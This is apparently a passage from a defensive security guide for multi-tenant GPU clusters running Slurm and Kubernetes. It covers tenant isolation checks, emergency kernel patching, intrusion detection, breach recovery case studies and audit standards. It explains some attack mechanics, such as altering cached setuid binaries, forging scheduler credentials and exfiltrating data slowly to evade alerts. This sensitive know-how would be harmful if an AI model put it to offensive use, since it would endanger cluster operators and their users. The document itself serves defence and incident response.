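The tenants included banks, telecom companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. Slurm's PrivateData setting and Kubernetes RBAC would not have hidden this information, because the monitoring system collects its own copy.

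Such data can reveal what a company is working on and how busy its AI service is. The testers say they could read logs as well as measurements, but the items they list are mostly names and numbers. Their account doesn't show that the dashboard exposed prompts, training data or model weights.

Prometheus has no built-in way to limit a user to part of its data. The provider can run a separate Prometheus server for each tenant, or put a shared server behind a proxy that identifies the tenant and restricts every query to that tenant's data. Separate servers take more work to maintain, but a mistake in one dashboard can't expose every tenant's data. Tenants should ask which of the provider's employees can read their logs, and whether that access needs the tenant's permission.

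### Requirements and checks for tenants

These checks don't change anything. Tenants should get the provider's agreement before testing anything outside their own machine. They should stop if they see another customer's name, as the testers did on the first InfiniBand network.

| Path | What to require | Check | Safe result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InfiniBand | Limited membership of the default partition, M_Key level 2 and the stricter directory setting | Run `grep 0xffff /sys/class/infiniband/*/ports/*/pkeys/*` | No InfiniBand port appears. Ethernet ports normally do |
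| BMC | A separate management network, restricted commands from the server, and no IPMI over the network | Ask for the address of the machine's own BMC and try to open its web page from the server | The connection fails. The provider must confirm the other two settings |
| DPU | Zero-trust mode with RShim disabled, and clean software for each new tenant | Run `sudo mlxconfig -d /dev/mst/<device> q INTERNAL_CPU_OFFLOAD_ENGINE` | The line shows "RO" and "ENABLED(0)" |
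| Storage | Access only from the tenant's own network, enforced by the server too | Run `showmount -e` with the name of the assigned NFS server | Only the tenant's directories appear. Some servers don't support this command |
| Monitoring | A separate database, or a proxy that restricts every query | Run the query `count(up)` in Grafana, which returns a number but no names | The number matches the programs monitored on the tenant's own machines |

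## Patching while jobs are running

A flaw in the Linux kernel that lets any local user become root is an emergency on a cluster where hundreds of people can run code. The lasting fix is a new kernel, but a machine normally has to reboot to start using it, which ends every job on that machine. If jobs may run for seven days, an administrator who doesn't want to kill any of them may have to wait a week to reboot.

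Administrators faced this problem repeatedly in 2026, beginning with Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), which became public on 29 April. According to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*, the Linux security team received a report of the flaw on 23 March, and developers committed a fix on 1 April. A working exploit appeared within 24 hours of the disclosure, when some distributions, including Red Hat's, still had no patched kernel.

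### A file that changes only in memory

Linux keeps recently used files in memory, in the page cache, to avoid rereading them from disk. The Copy Fail vulnerability let a user change the cached copy of a file that they were only allowed to read. An attacker could alter the cached copy of a setuid program owned by root, such as su, and then start the program to run their own code as root.

UCLA warns that a forensic examination of the disk may find nothing, because the file on disk stays the same. A reboot removes the altered copy in memory, along with the evidence. Containers don't protect against the attack, because they all share the machine's kernel.

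Every user of a cluster already has the initial access to the machine that an attacker needs. An attacker who gains root on one Slurm node can usually get the MUNGE key too.

### The first 24 hours

Several centres closed their login nodes and let jobs continue. Harvard FAS Research Computing shut its login and Open OnDemand nodes when no fix was available. The closure lasted about 16 hours (IsDown, *Login and OOD node access restricted due to serious security issue*, 2026). EPFL, in Lausanne, announced the same measure on 30 April (*Security Incident*). By the next day, staff had verified the installed programs, replaced all passwords and begun restarting nodes (EPFL, *Security Update*, 2026).

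Heidelberg University ended its closure at 4:36 p.m. on 30 April. Sigma2, Norway's national supercomputing organisation, restricted access to several systems that morning and had patched three supercomputers by 7:42 p.m., according to its *Security incident, copy.fail* (2026).

Other centres killed running jobs. Penn State ICDS's *Security Advisory 2026-04-30* (2026) says staff chose to reboot immediately rather than stay exposed. Georgia Tech gave users about 90 minutes' notice before it shut down three clusters with nearly 2,000 compute nodes, and it refunded the cancelled jobs on two of them. Pingoru's *Georgia Tech IT incident* (2026) says the incident lasted just under 23 hours.

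Closing the login nodes was a sensible first step where no patch existed, because it caused little disruption and stopped most people from trying the exploit. But a job already waiting in the queue could contain the exploit, so the scheduler also has to stop starting jobs.

There is little public evidence that attackers used Copy Fail on clusters. CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws, but Microsoft described the exploitation as limited and mostly proof-of-concept testing, according to It's FOSS's *Should You Be Worried About The Copy Fail Linux Exploit?*. Neither EPFL nor OSG, which had paused its pool of shared computing sites, saw any sign of a compromise. This is only moderately reassuring, because the exploit itself may leave no trace on disk. Research clusters were also targets, as the breach of South Africa's Lengau cluster showed (MyBroadband's *South Africa's flagship supercomputer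 hacked* (2026)).

### Nine deadlines in twelve weeks

EGI (2026) told its member sites to patch Copy Fail, apply a mitigation or disable the affected services by 13 May, or risk suspension. Eight similar notices followed by 23 July:

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | First notice | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) | Become root | EGI, 30 April | 13 May |
| CVE-2026-43284 (Dirty Frag) | Become root | EGI, 8 May | 16 May |
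| CVE-2026-46300 (Fragnesia) | Become root | EGI, 13 May | 21 May |
| CVE-2026-46333 | Read the machine's private SSH keys and password file | EGI, 15 May | 23 May |
| CVE-2026-46243 | Become root through software for Windows file shares | EGI, 28 May | 5 June |
| CVE-2026-46331 | Run code in the kernel, or crash it | EGI, 23 June | 4 July |
| CVE-2026-43503 (DirtyClone) | Become root | EGI, 26 June | 4 July |
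| CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) | Compromise the host from a virtual machine | EGI, 7 July | 15 July |
| CVE-2026-64600 | Gain higher privileges through the XFS filesystem | EGI, 23 July | 31 July |

Most sites had eight days. An administrator who started a seven-day wait for each flaw would have had nodes waiting for more than half of the twelve weeks. Patching CVE-2026-46333 or the MUNGE flaw did not invalidate keys that someone had already copied.

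The University of Tartu closed its cluster twice in July. On 9 July, administrators stopped logins and new jobs but let running jobs continue. They reopened the login nodes the next morning, then closed them again for several hours (Pingoru, *UTHPC incident*, 2026). The cluster's second closure, for the XFS flaw, lasted 23.5 hours, according to UTHPC's *Newly Disclosed Linux kernel Security Incident*.

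One of the two flaws behind the first closure was CVE-2026-46242, or Bad Epoll. The published exploit failed on version 9 of Red Hat's kernel and its relatives, so EGI did not advise sites to shut users out over this flaw. Tartu may have been more worried about the other flaw, CVE-2026-43499. EGI's advice shows why an administrator should check whether an exploit works on the cluster's distribution before closing the cluster.

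Another emergency came in October, when researchers' reports on six Linux flaws reached public mailing lists before fixes were ready. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one flaw that came with a working root exploit. It was in code that the Dirty Frag fix had missed, so a site that had patched everything in May could still be vulnerable.

### Six ways to respond

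| Response | What it stops | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close logins | New commands from users | Queued and running jobs, and any web page or API that accepts jobs |
| Stop new jobs | Exploits waiting in the queue | Running jobs |
| Kill running jobs | All user code on the compute nodes | Lost work, and a closed cluster until the fix is in place |
| Apply a temporary mitigation | The known exploit, sometimes without a reboot | Variants of the exploit, and side effects on users' software |
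| Patch the running kernel | The flaw, without a reboot | Any flaw for which no live patch exists |
| Reboot nodes in rotation | The flaw, as each node becomes free | Nodes that are still waiting for their jobs to end |

These measures work best together. An administrator can close logins for a few hours, apply a mitigation, reopen logins, and then reboot the compute nodes in rotation. Without a mitigation, reopening logins before the compute nodes are patched is risky, because a user with a job on an unpatched node can usually SSH into it.

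A mitigation may not work on every distribution. The first advice for Copy Fail was to disable a kernel module, but UTHPC's *Possible temporary service interruptions due to Critical Linux Kernel Vulnerability (CVE-2026-31431)* reported that this failed on Red Hat and SUSE systems. It recommended a startup option instead, which required a reboot. EGI also pointed sites to a filter from CERN's security team. Dirty Frag was easier to mitigate because administrators could unload the affected modules without rebooting.

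Mitigations can also break jobs. In June, the University of California, Riverside restricted ptrace, a Linux function for inspecting other processes. Some MPI programs then failed because their processes could no longer read each other's memory directly (UCR HPCC's *User alerts for HPCC's computing resources* (2026)). To mitigate a flaw in August, OSG (2026) suggested disabling unprivileged user namespaces but warned that other software needs them. That software includes rootless containers, which some training jobs use.

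Live patching replaces the faulty code in a running kernel. Fusion Arc Hosting's *Critical Linux Kernel Security Maintenance (Fragnesia)* (2026) reports that a web host fixed Fragnesia this way with no downtime. Live patching is harder on a GPU cluster because the patch has to match the cluster's exact kernel and work with its GPU and storage drivers. It is worth testing in advance, but an administrator shouldn't count on having a live patch the day a vulnerability is disclosed.

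For rebooting in rotation, Slurm has a built-in command:

`scontrol reboot ASAP nextstate=RESUME <nodes>`

Slurm's `scontrol reboot ASAP` command stops new jobs from starting on the listed nodes, reboots each node when its jobs end and returns it to service. The site has to configure a reboot program first. Ohio Supercomputer Center's *Rolling Reboot for Security Fix* (2026) describes rolling reboots of three clusters that did not interrupt running jobs. The reboots began on 11 June, 29 nodes remained on 17 June, and staff announced completion on 22 June.

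On Kubernetes, the program Kured can reboot nodes one at a time when an update requires it. CSCS normally allows this on weekdays between 09:00 and 15:00, with exceptions for urgent patches (CSCS's *Node updates*). If each reboot took ten minutes, 125 nodes would take four working days. Rebooting one node at a time suits web services, but a training job that runs across many nodes might crash at every reboot. The administrator should instead pause such a job after a checkpoint and reboot all its nodes together.

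### The cost on 1,000 GPUs

Suppose a cluster has 125 nodes with eight GPUs each. All the GPUs are busy, every job runs for seven days, and the jobs' end times are spread evenly over the week, so the average job has run for 84 hours and has 84 hours left. Rebooting one node takes an hour. Shutting down, patching and testing the whole cluster takes 12 hours, the time that Riverside set aside on 8 May.

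| Choice | GPU-hours lost | Days that users' code runs on unpatched nodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kill all jobs, without checkpoints | 84,000 of work + 12,000 idle = 96,000 | 0 |
| Kill all jobs, with hourly checkpoints | 500 of work + 12,000 idle = 12,500 | 0 |
| Stop new jobs and reboot when the cluster is empty | 84,000 + 12,000, all idle = 96,000 | 7 |
| Reboot each node when its job ends | 1,000 idle | 7 |
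| The same, with a one-day job limit | 1,000 idle | 1 |

Emptying the whole cluster before patching is the worst choice here. It wastes as much GPU time as killing every job without a checkpoint and leaves the cluster exposed for a week, although users keep their results.

With hourly checkpoints, killing the jobs loses 11,500 more GPU-hours than rebooting in rotation. This is about 1,640 GPU-hours for each day of exposure avoided, or 7% of the cluster's daily capacity. Without checkpoints, the loss is about 13,600 GPU-hours for each day of exposure avoided, more than half of daily capacity.

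The table counts exposure until the last node is patched, because an attacker needs only one node to get the MUNGE key. A mitigation that works without a reboot can cut the exposure to a few hours, and the administrator can then reboot the nodes in rotation, which takes 1,000 GPU-hours. If no mitigation exists and a public exploit works on the cluster's distribution, killing the jobs is usually justified. Users should get enough warning to save their work, even if that is only an hour.

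### Drivers and filesystems that delay a new kernel

A patched kernel may be ready before the cluster can use it, because several other components depend on the kernel version:

| Component | What can go wrong | Test after the reboot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPU driver | Its kernel module doesn't load, and the node has no usable GPUs | Run a short program on every GPU |
| Network driver | InfiniBand fails, or GPUs can't exchange data through it directly | Run a communication test between two nodes |
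| Filesystem client | The node can't mount Lustre | Read and write a file on the shared filesystem |
| Container toolkit | Containers start without the libraries of the new GPU driver | Start a container and list its GPUs |

The Hamburg University of Technology took all its AlmaLinux 9 machines offline, including every GPU node. A new kernel was ready for testing on 8 July, but the cluster also needed an overdue Lustre update. Another flaw affected the remaining machines the next day, and the university did not announce that all nodes were back until 20 July (TUHH's *HPC Partially/Fully Shut Down* (2026)). Installing the Lustre update before the emergency would have caused less trouble.

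An update can also appear to succeed but break particular programs. After the Ohio centre upgraded its operating system on 12 May, CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, could no longer register part of the network card's memory. Programs in which the GPU itself starts network transfers could therefore fail, according to Ohio Supercomputer Center's *cuMemHostRegister Fails with CUDA_ERROR_INVALID_VALUE on RHEL 9.6* (2026). A test that only listed the GPUs would not have detected this problem.

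Clemson University's *Spring 2026 Maintenance is Complete!* (2026) lists a new kernel, GPU driver and Slurm version in the same maintenance period. Combining updates reduces downtime but makes the cause of a failure harder to find. In an emergency, the administrator should install the new kernel and change only what it requires.

### Shortening the wait

A shorter time limit on jobs helps most. With a one-day limit, a seven-day training run needs six restarts. If each restart takes 15 minutes, the run loses 1.5 hours, or less than 1% of its time. The job may also have to queue again each time, so the scheduler should give continuing runs priority. Programs that can't save a checkpoint need a separate partition with a longer limit, on as few nodes as possible.

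A Slurm reservation prevents jobs from starting if they would run into a planned shutdown. Short jobs can still use the nodes until then, and Riverside tells users whose jobs are stuck in the queue to resubmit them with a shorter time limit.

Early notice from a vendor makes reservations much more useful. By 24 August, SchedMD had privately warned customers about the flaws it would fix on 2 September. UC Davis HPC's *Emergency Slurm update September 2nd* (2026) shows that the university reserved 2 September nine days ahead, long enough for any seven-day job to finish. Sites without a support contract should ask whether they can receive these warnings.

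Spare machines keep the cluster usable during reboots. UMBC's *Downtime Complete* describes extra login nodes that share the load, so staff can restart one while users work on another. A second machine running slurmctld can take over while the first reboots.

Many clusters start their compute nodes from a common disk image. The administrator can build an image with the new kernel and matching drivers, test it on a few nodes, and let the others load it when they reboot. If something fails, the previous image remains available for comparison. Once the new image works, the administrator should remove the old one from service, or a node may later start with the vulnerable kernel.

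### Tracking minimum versions

Installing an update doesn't prove that a machine is using it. OSG therefore told sites to check the running kernel. A list of minimum versions makes this quick:

| Software | Minimum | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel on compute nodes | The fixed package named by the distribution | `scontrol show node` or `kubectl get nodes -o wide` |
| Kernel on NFS servers | 6.12.117, 6.18.61 or 7.3.2, or the distribution's fixed package | `uname -r` |
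| MUNGE | 0.5.18 | `munged --version`, and confirm that munged has restarted since the update |
| Slurm | 26.05.4, 25.11.8 or 25.05.9 | `sinfo -o "%n %v"` lists the version of slurmd on each node |

Distributions often add a fix to an older kernel without changing its main version number, so the administrator has to compare the full package version with the distribution's notice.

The list must include storage servers, because patching the compute nodes doesn't protect them. The NFS versions fix NFS2ROOT (CVE-2026-99362), which researchers used to gain root on a server over the network without logging in. *Critical vulnerability in the Linux kernel NFS server (NFS2ROOT)* (Paločková, 2026) says the server must reboot after the update. The reboot interrupts file access for every job that uses the server.

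Nodes that were switched off or under repair during an update are easy to miss. Slurm can run a health-check script on each node at regular intervals, and the script can drain any node whose kernel is older than a set minimum version. The administrator only has to raise that minimum when the next flaw appears.

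## Detecting an intrusion and returning to service

Patching a flaw doesn't remove an attacker who has already used it. Administrators also need records that would show an intrusion, and a way to reopen the cluster without letting the attacker back in.

### Records to check

| Record | Signs of an intrusion | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSH log | Several accounts log in from one address, or one account from an unfamiliar network | An attacker who works from the user's own computer |
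| sudo log | Someone who isn't an administrator runs commands as root | An exploit that gives root without sudo |
| Slurm accounting | A long-idle account submits jobs, or a user submits a job without being logged in | Programs started outside Slurm |
| Kubernetes audit log | A service account lists Secrets, creates a privileged pod or connects from an outside address | Commands sent directly to a kubelet |
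| List of setuid files | A file is not in the clean image | Changes to a program's copy in memory |
| GPU measurements | A GPU is busy although the scheduler has given it no job | A miner inside an ordinary job |
| Network records | A compute node keeps a connection open to an unknown address, or sends far more data than usual | Slow copying among normal transfers |

Some attacks appear only when an administrator compares two records. If someone forges a MUNGE credential, Slurm records the job under the victim's name and the entry looks normal. But the SSH log may show that the victim wasn't logged in at the time. Web portals and scheduled jobs cause the same mismatch, so the administrator has to rule those out. This command lists jobs since a chosen date, with the command that submitted each one:

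`sacct --allusers --starttime=2026-05-20 --format=JobID,User,Submit,NodeList,SubmitLine%80`

With AccountingStoreFlags=job_script, Slurm also keeps a copy of each batch script in its database, which helps if the attacker deletes the original.

An administrator can list the setuid files on a machine's main filesystem with `find / -xdev -type f -perm -4000`. A file's name and location can be better clues than its checksum. In 2020, British centres shared checksums for the attackers' two hidden files, but warned that the attackers might have compiled the programs separately on each machine, which would change the checksums. Davenport told his team not to bother with the checksums, because nobody has a legitimate use for a setuid file called .fonts. An attacker with root access can make the machine's own commands hide files, so it's safer to copy the disk and search the copy on a clean machine.

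On a self-installed Kubernetes cluster, the API server keeps no audit log until the administrator supplies a policy such as this one:

```yaml
apiVersion: audit.k8s.io/v1
kind: Policy
omitStages: ["RequestReceived"]
rules:
- level: Metadata
  resources:
  - group: ""
    resources: ["secrets", "serviceaccounts/token"]
  - group: "authentication.k8s.io"
    resources: ["tokenreviews"]
- level: Request
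  verbs: ["create", "update", "patch", "delete", "deletecollection"]
- level: Metadata
```

Kubernetes applies the first rule that matches a request. The first rule here records who asked for a Secret or token but omits the contents, which someone reading the log could otherwise steal. The second stores the full text of other changes, so investigators can see what a suspicious pod was allowed to do. That text may include passwords that users put in a pod's settings, so few people should have access to the log. The log shows when someone opened a shell in a pod, but not what they typed.

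### Why mining is easier to notice than theft

A cryptocurrency miner uses computing power for as long as it runs, and other users may notice the loss. At South Africa's Lengau supercomputer, the first sign of trouble on 25 May 2026 was poor performance across the cluster, according to MyBroadband. A miner also has to stay in contact with a server outside the cluster.

An attacker needs to copy a file only once, and the original stays in place. Suppose a cluster normally sends 20 terabytes a day to its users. An attacker who copies a one-terabyte checkpoint at 10 MB per second needs about 28 hours and raises outgoing traffic by only 4%. An alert on total traffic would probably miss that increase. An alert on new destinations is more likely to catch the theft, especially on compute nodes that rarely need internet access.

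Operators often can't say whether an attacker took any data. Eight days after the first warning, Davenport reported no evidence "either way". Lengau's operators first told users that their stored data was likely compromised. A spokesman for CSIR, its parent organisation, later said there was no evidence of this (The Citizen's *Cybersecurity breach forces SA’s supercomputer offline*). A lack of evidence is reassuring only if the site had records that would have shown the theft. Linux's audit system can record each time a program opens a chosen file, such as unreleased model weights, but anyone with root access can turn it off.

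### Sending logs to another machine

An attacker with root can edit any log on the machine, as attackers did with the log cleaner from 2020. Each machine should therefore send its log entries to a separate server as soon as it writes them. That server needs its own administrator accounts and keys, because otherwise a credential stolen from the cluster may work there too. The attacker can still keep a machine from sending entries, so an alert should go off when a busy login node stops sending them.

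The earliest known attack of the 2020 campaign came four months before most centres responded, so a site that deleted its logs after 30 days could not have traced it. A year is a better minimum retention period, and text logs take up little space compared with training data.

Good logs can also shorten a closure. In May 2026, the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich closed the login nodes of its AI systems for 16 hours because of a newly published vulnerability and ended all running jobs. LRZ's *AI Systems Resume Operations* (2026) says staff applied mitigations and found no sign of publicly known attack methods in the logs before reopening the nodes. The log check was sensible, but it couldn't rule out an unpublished method.

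### The University of Bath, 11 to 22 May 2020

Bath's cluster, Balena, had about 400 users, half of them students, and the university had no incident plan for it. At 23:23 on Monday 11 May, the cluster's manager, who was on paternity leave, forwarded a warning to its system administrator. The subject line, "Issues with ARCHER and (potentially) Cirrus", didn't mention an attack, and Davenport calls it weak. The team began work at 13:36 the next day, 14 hours later, and asked Davenport to lead the response.

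On Tuesday evening, the system administrator saw no sign that anyone had gained root. On Wednesday morning, Davenport discovered that the mail system was classifying the team's incident emails as spam. By 15:07, the system administrator and the IT security manager agreed that attackers had compromised Balena, and the team took it offline, almost 40 hours after the warning. A phone list or a chat group outside the university's mail system would have been a useful backup.

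The security manager had already decided at 08:58 on Wednesday that data protection law didn't require a notification. The slides record no review of that decision after the team confirmed the compromise. Other sites should repeat the assessment whenever the facts change.

The team then had to decide how many credentials to reset. Staff at Isambard, a regional supercomputer, suggested disabling all SSH keys, because the attackers had probably used them to spread. Davenport noted that this would be a serious nuisance for users. Balena used the same passwords as the university's other services, so standard practice would have been to reset them for all 25,000 people at Bath, just before its first online exams the following Monday. Davenport limited the reset to people who were active on Balena between 3 and 15 May, when an attacker might have been recording passwords there.

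The limited password reset was defensible, but it probably did not cover everyone at risk. The team had already reported that attackers also accessed the university's general Linux service, where other people could have typed their passwords. Davenport acknowledges that the team should have been clearer about which users were affected.

The case for replacing every key was stronger, since the attackers probably got in with stolen keys. Bath's decision about keys isn't in the slides. In Stuttgart, all users had to change their passwords and replace their keys by 3 June (HLRS's *Password change*). TU Dresden took all old private and public keys out of use and required a passphrase on new ones.

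Balena ran an old Linux release, Scientific Linux 6.9, and the company that had assembled the cluster had gone into liquidation. The system administrator tried to build version 6.10 but ran into problems with the storage system, which came from a different vendor. On 20 May, the team still didn't know how the attackers had gained root, so it had no reason to expect 6.10 to be safe. It chose an updated 6.9 and reopened the cluster on 22 May, nine days after it closed.

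This was a reasonable risk only because the team had a good idea of how the attackers had logged in and could make logging in that way harder, even though the method they used to gain root might still work. Bath's next cluster has two sets of head nodes, so staff can rebuild one while the other is in use.

### Lengau, compromised twice in a week

After the slowdown on 25 May, Lengau's operators shut down the compute nodes, restored them all to their original image and let users back in while still investigating the cause. On 30 May, they had to take the cluster offline again and cut its internet connections in both directions. They found mining malware and told users that passwords and private keys were likely compromised.

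Restoring an image removes malware from a node's disk, but it leaves stolen passwords unchanged and brings back the image's original flaws. Restoring can also erase evidence of how the attackers got in. The operators haven't said which of these problems let the attackers return.

The fullest official explanation is a written reply to parliament by the science minister, Blade Nzimande. He blamed "vulnerabilities associated with the legacy high-performance computing system", parts of which no longer had full vendor support (Mzekandaba (2026), in *Cause of breach on SA’s supercomputer revealed*). This is consistent with a flaw that survived the reimaging, but it's too vague to identify one. The remedies include account reviews, better network separation and monitoring for abnormal workloads.

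The operators first expected the second closure to last up to two days, then a week or two. On 2 June, they estimated a return on 8 June at the earliest. The minister's reply, which Mzekandaba reported on 24 August, gives no date.

### Fugaku's changing explanation

In November 2026, attackers entered the internal network of Japan's Fugaku supercomputer through a public web page that displayed its status. RIKEN, the institute that runs Fugaku, confirmed the intrusion at 16:33 on 13 November, and at 22:07 it isolated the system they had come through. It cut off outside access at 04:30 the next morning, about 12 hours after confirming the intrusion. On 15 November, it stopped all jobs and disabled every user's login key.

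The attackers had collected 430 credentials for other systems from users' home directories, including 233 private keys without a passphrase. They had also taken a key that gave administrator access to Fugaku's servers, according to 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026). RIKEN found that the attackers had tried some of the stolen credentials elsewhere. Kyoto University decided to turn on multi-factor login for its own supercomputer the day the breach became public (凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia).

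RIKEN's first report on the Fugaku intrusion listed fixing the exploited software flaw as the first remedy. On 3 December, RIKEN told a government committee that the attackers had exploited a combination of settings, not a software flaw (GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、原因は脆弱性ではなく「設定の組み合わせ」* (2026)). If RIKEN had installed updates and reopened in November, attackers could still have used the same route. Fugaku was still offline in early December, and RIKEN plans to separate its public services from the management network before reopening.

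### A recovery order

These cases support the following order:

1. **Isolate the cluster.** Block traffic in both directions on network equipment outside the cluster and stop new jobs. Leave affected machines switched on. Immediately cancel any stolen credentials that work elsewhere, such as cloud keys, and tell users to do the same at other centres.
2. **Preserve evidence.** Copy the memory of affected machines first, then their disks. Save the scheduler, audit and network records.
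3. **Find the entry path.** Work out both how the attackers logged in and how they gained root.
4. **Rebuild from clean images.** Fix the weakness in the image first. Start with the machines that install or control the others, then rebuild the login and compute nodes.
5. **Replace all credentials.**
6. **Check home directories and shared software.**
7. **Reopen in stages.**

| Steps in the wrong order | What goes wrong |
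| --- | --- |
| Collect evidence before isolating | The attacker can keep copying data, notice the investigation and delete files |
| Rebuild before preserving evidence | The new image overwrites traces of the entry path |
| Rebuild before finding the entry path | The new machines may have the same weakness |
| Issue new credentials before rebuilding | The attacker can read them on machines they still control |
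| Check home directories before cancelling old credentials | An attacker who still has a way in can alter the files again |
| Reopen before checking home directories | A user's login may run the attacker's code |

Cancelling credentials and issuing new ones are separate steps. In May 2020, HZDR deleted the old SSH keys immediately, then gave users a week to change their passwords and get new keys.

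Sometimes a site can't determine the whole entry path from the evidence. It can then set a deadline and reopen as Bath did, but it should first close every known route, limit who can log in and watch the logs more closely.

### Replacing credentials

| Credential | What to do | What is easy to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSH keys and passwords | Remove all old keys and have users create new ones on their own computers | The login nodes' own host keys, which an attacker could use to imitate them |
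| MUNGE or auth/slurm key | Stop Slurm and install a new key everywhere, with no overlap | Nodes under repair, old images and backups |
| Slurm's token-signing key | Replace it on the machines that run slurmctld and slurmdbd | Trusted public keys that the attacker added |
| Kubernetes service accounts | Delete tokens stored as Secrets and recreate the pods. If the attacker could read the signing key, replace that too | Tokens that outside software uses |
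| Kubernetes certificates | Replace the certificate authority if a powerful certificate is missing or stolen, because Kubernetes can't revoke it | Administrators' laptops and deployment tools |
| Cloud roles | Replace permanent keys and revoke the roles' active sessions | New users or keys that the attacker created |

Replacing credentials doesn't remove permissions that the attacker gave to another account, so the administrator should also look for unfamiliar Linux accounts, Slurm Administrators and Kubernetes role bindings. Restoring etcd from a backup made during the intrusion would bring back the attacker's Kubernetes objects, so it's safer to recreate the cluster from reviewed configuration files.

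### Home directories and reopening

Reimaging the nodes doesn't change the shared filesystem. The administrator should mount it read-only on a clean machine and compare it with a snapshot from before the intrusion. The most important files to check are authorized_keys, SSH config files, shell start-up files and shared Python environments. If no snapshot is old enough, the administrator can move these files aside and give every user fresh defaults. Users will lose some personal settings but keep their research data.

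Administrators can then reopen a few nodes for test accounts, followed by a small group of users. Once the logs look normal, they can let everyone else back in, then restore outgoing connections and unattended workflows last. The second compromise of Lengau came five days after the first signs of trouble, so administrators should keep monitoring closely for at least several weeks, even if the first day is quiet.

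## Auditing a cluster against published guidance

An audit compares a cluster's settings and behaviour with a written standard. No published standard covers a GPU cluster that runs both Slurm and Kubernetes, so an auditor has to combine several standards and add their own checks.

### The main documents

NIST, the US standards institute, published SP 800-223, its guide to high-performance computing (HPC) security, in February 2024. It divides a cluster into four zones:

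- The access zone contains login nodes, web portals and file-transfer nodes.
- The management zone contains the scheduler, configuration tools and logs.
- The high-performance computing zone contains the compute nodes and their fast network.
- The data storage zone contains the shared filesystems.

The zones help an auditor decide who should have access to each part of a cluster. Ordinary users, for example, should never be able to log in to a management or storage server. But NIST calls the publication "a conceptual guide, not a checklist", so an auditor can't use it to pass or fail a cluster.

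SP 800-234 is closer to a checklist. The public draft of *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) starts with the 287 controls in NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems, adds a limit on simultaneous sessions, and gives HPC-specific advice on 60 of the controls. The final version came out on 4 May 2026, according to NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*. It still tailors 60 controls (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), but its wording may differ from the draft's, so an auditor should cite the final text.

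The best-known government advice for Kubernetes is the *Kubernetes Hardening Guide*, which two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, first published in August 2021. Version 1.2 dates from August 2022, and parts of it are now out of date. It describes the built-in check that enforces the Pod Security Standards as a beta feature, and it has an appendix on an older mechanism that Kubernetes has since removed.

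The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit, publishes a Kubernetes benchmark that explains how to check and correct each setting it recommends. CIS (2026) announced version 2.0.0 in May, with updated procedures for 23 recommendations. Version 2.0.1 followed in June and supports Kubernetes 1.34 and 1.35 but not 1.36. CIS has separate benchmarks for Amazon's and Microsoft's managed Kubernetes services.

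SchedMD and NVIDIA spread their security advice across the manuals for individual features. These manuals cover Slurm's keys, job limits and InfiniBand much more precisely than the government documents do. Defaults change between releases, so the auditor should read the manual for the installed version.

### What they ask for

| Subject | NIST's HPC overlay (2025 draft) | NSA and CISA |
| --- | --- | --- |
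| Authentication | A second factor to enter the cluster, and again when a user changes identity. Connections between nodes under the same identity may omit it | Strong user authentication, no static password files and no anonymous requests |
| User separation | Users can log in only to compute nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them. The site clears GPU data before the next user | Separate roles for each group, with network policies and resource limits for namespaces |
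| Logging | Central logs, with the most detail from the management zone, then the access zone | Logs from every level, sent outside the cluster |
| Patching | Deadlines set by the site, with special handling for long jobs | Prompt patches, periodic vulnerability scans and penetration tests |

The rule about changing identity is not enough on Slurm clusters, because someone who steals a Slurm key can bypass the second factor. The auditor has to check separately how the key is protected.

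The overlay gives logs from compute nodes low priority to avoid duplicate entries and slowing jobs. This is reasonable for detailed records of parallel programs, but NIST also warns that root on one compute node may be equivalent to root on every system in the cluster. A site should therefore log all logins and administrator commands on compute nodes, since these produce few entries.

### Conflicts with GPU practice

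NSA and CISA recommend blocking privileged containers and containers that use the node's network. Almost every GPU cluster would fail a literal application of this rule, because driver pods and some InfiniBand jobs need exceptions. A better test is whether the site has a short list of exceptions and an admission rule that rejects all other such containers. CIS leaves some room for exceptions in its benchmark. Several of the policy recommendations there are only to "minimize" risky settings, according to Kubermatic, which sells a Kubernetes platform.

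The two sets of government advice differ on encryption. NSA and CISA want TLS for all traffic in a Kubernetes cluster. Guo and colleagues accept that encrypting internal HPC traffic may not be practical yet, and suggest private networks that outsiders can't reach. For a training cluster, the auditor should require TLS for commands and logins but accept a private network for data that GPUs exchange during a job. A provider with several customers also needs to separate them on that network.

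NSA and CISA recommend disabling anonymous requests at the API server, but health checks rely on them. The auditor should test what anonymous users can do, and fail the cluster if they can do more than read health and version information.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a job may outlast the site's patching deadline but don't say how long patching can be delayed. The site should therefore set two deadlines for a serious flaw, one for a temporary mitigation and one for the last reboot.

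### The cost in performance

NIST advises sites to measure how much each security tool slows the system, but neither its guide nor the draft overlay gives figures. Measurements from MIT Lincoln Laboratory's firewall and SURF's secure platform show that the slowdown depends heavily on the workload, so each site needs to run its own tests.

Even a small slowdown wastes a lot of computing time on a large cluster. If a monitoring agent slows every job by 1% on 512 GPUs, the site loses about 123 GPU-hours a day, as if about five GPUs were always idle. The administrator can measure the slowdown by running the same training job several times with and without the agent. The test should use many nodes, because a distributed job often waits for its slowest node.

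Malware scans can take far longer if every node scans the shared filesystem. If the filesystem holds 200 TB and can supply 10 GB per second, one full scan takes about 5.6 hours. If 64 nodes each scan everything, the scans take almost 15 days and leave no bandwidth for jobs. Guo and colleagues advise against such repeated scans and note that even one full scan may be impractical.

NIST lists GPU resets and reboots after each job as possible ways to clean nodes between users. If a reboot takes ten minutes, a node loses 14% of its time when it runs one-hour jobs and 0.7% when it runs day-long jobs. Resetting the GPUs is therefore more practical than rebooting for short jobs.

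### What the documents leave out

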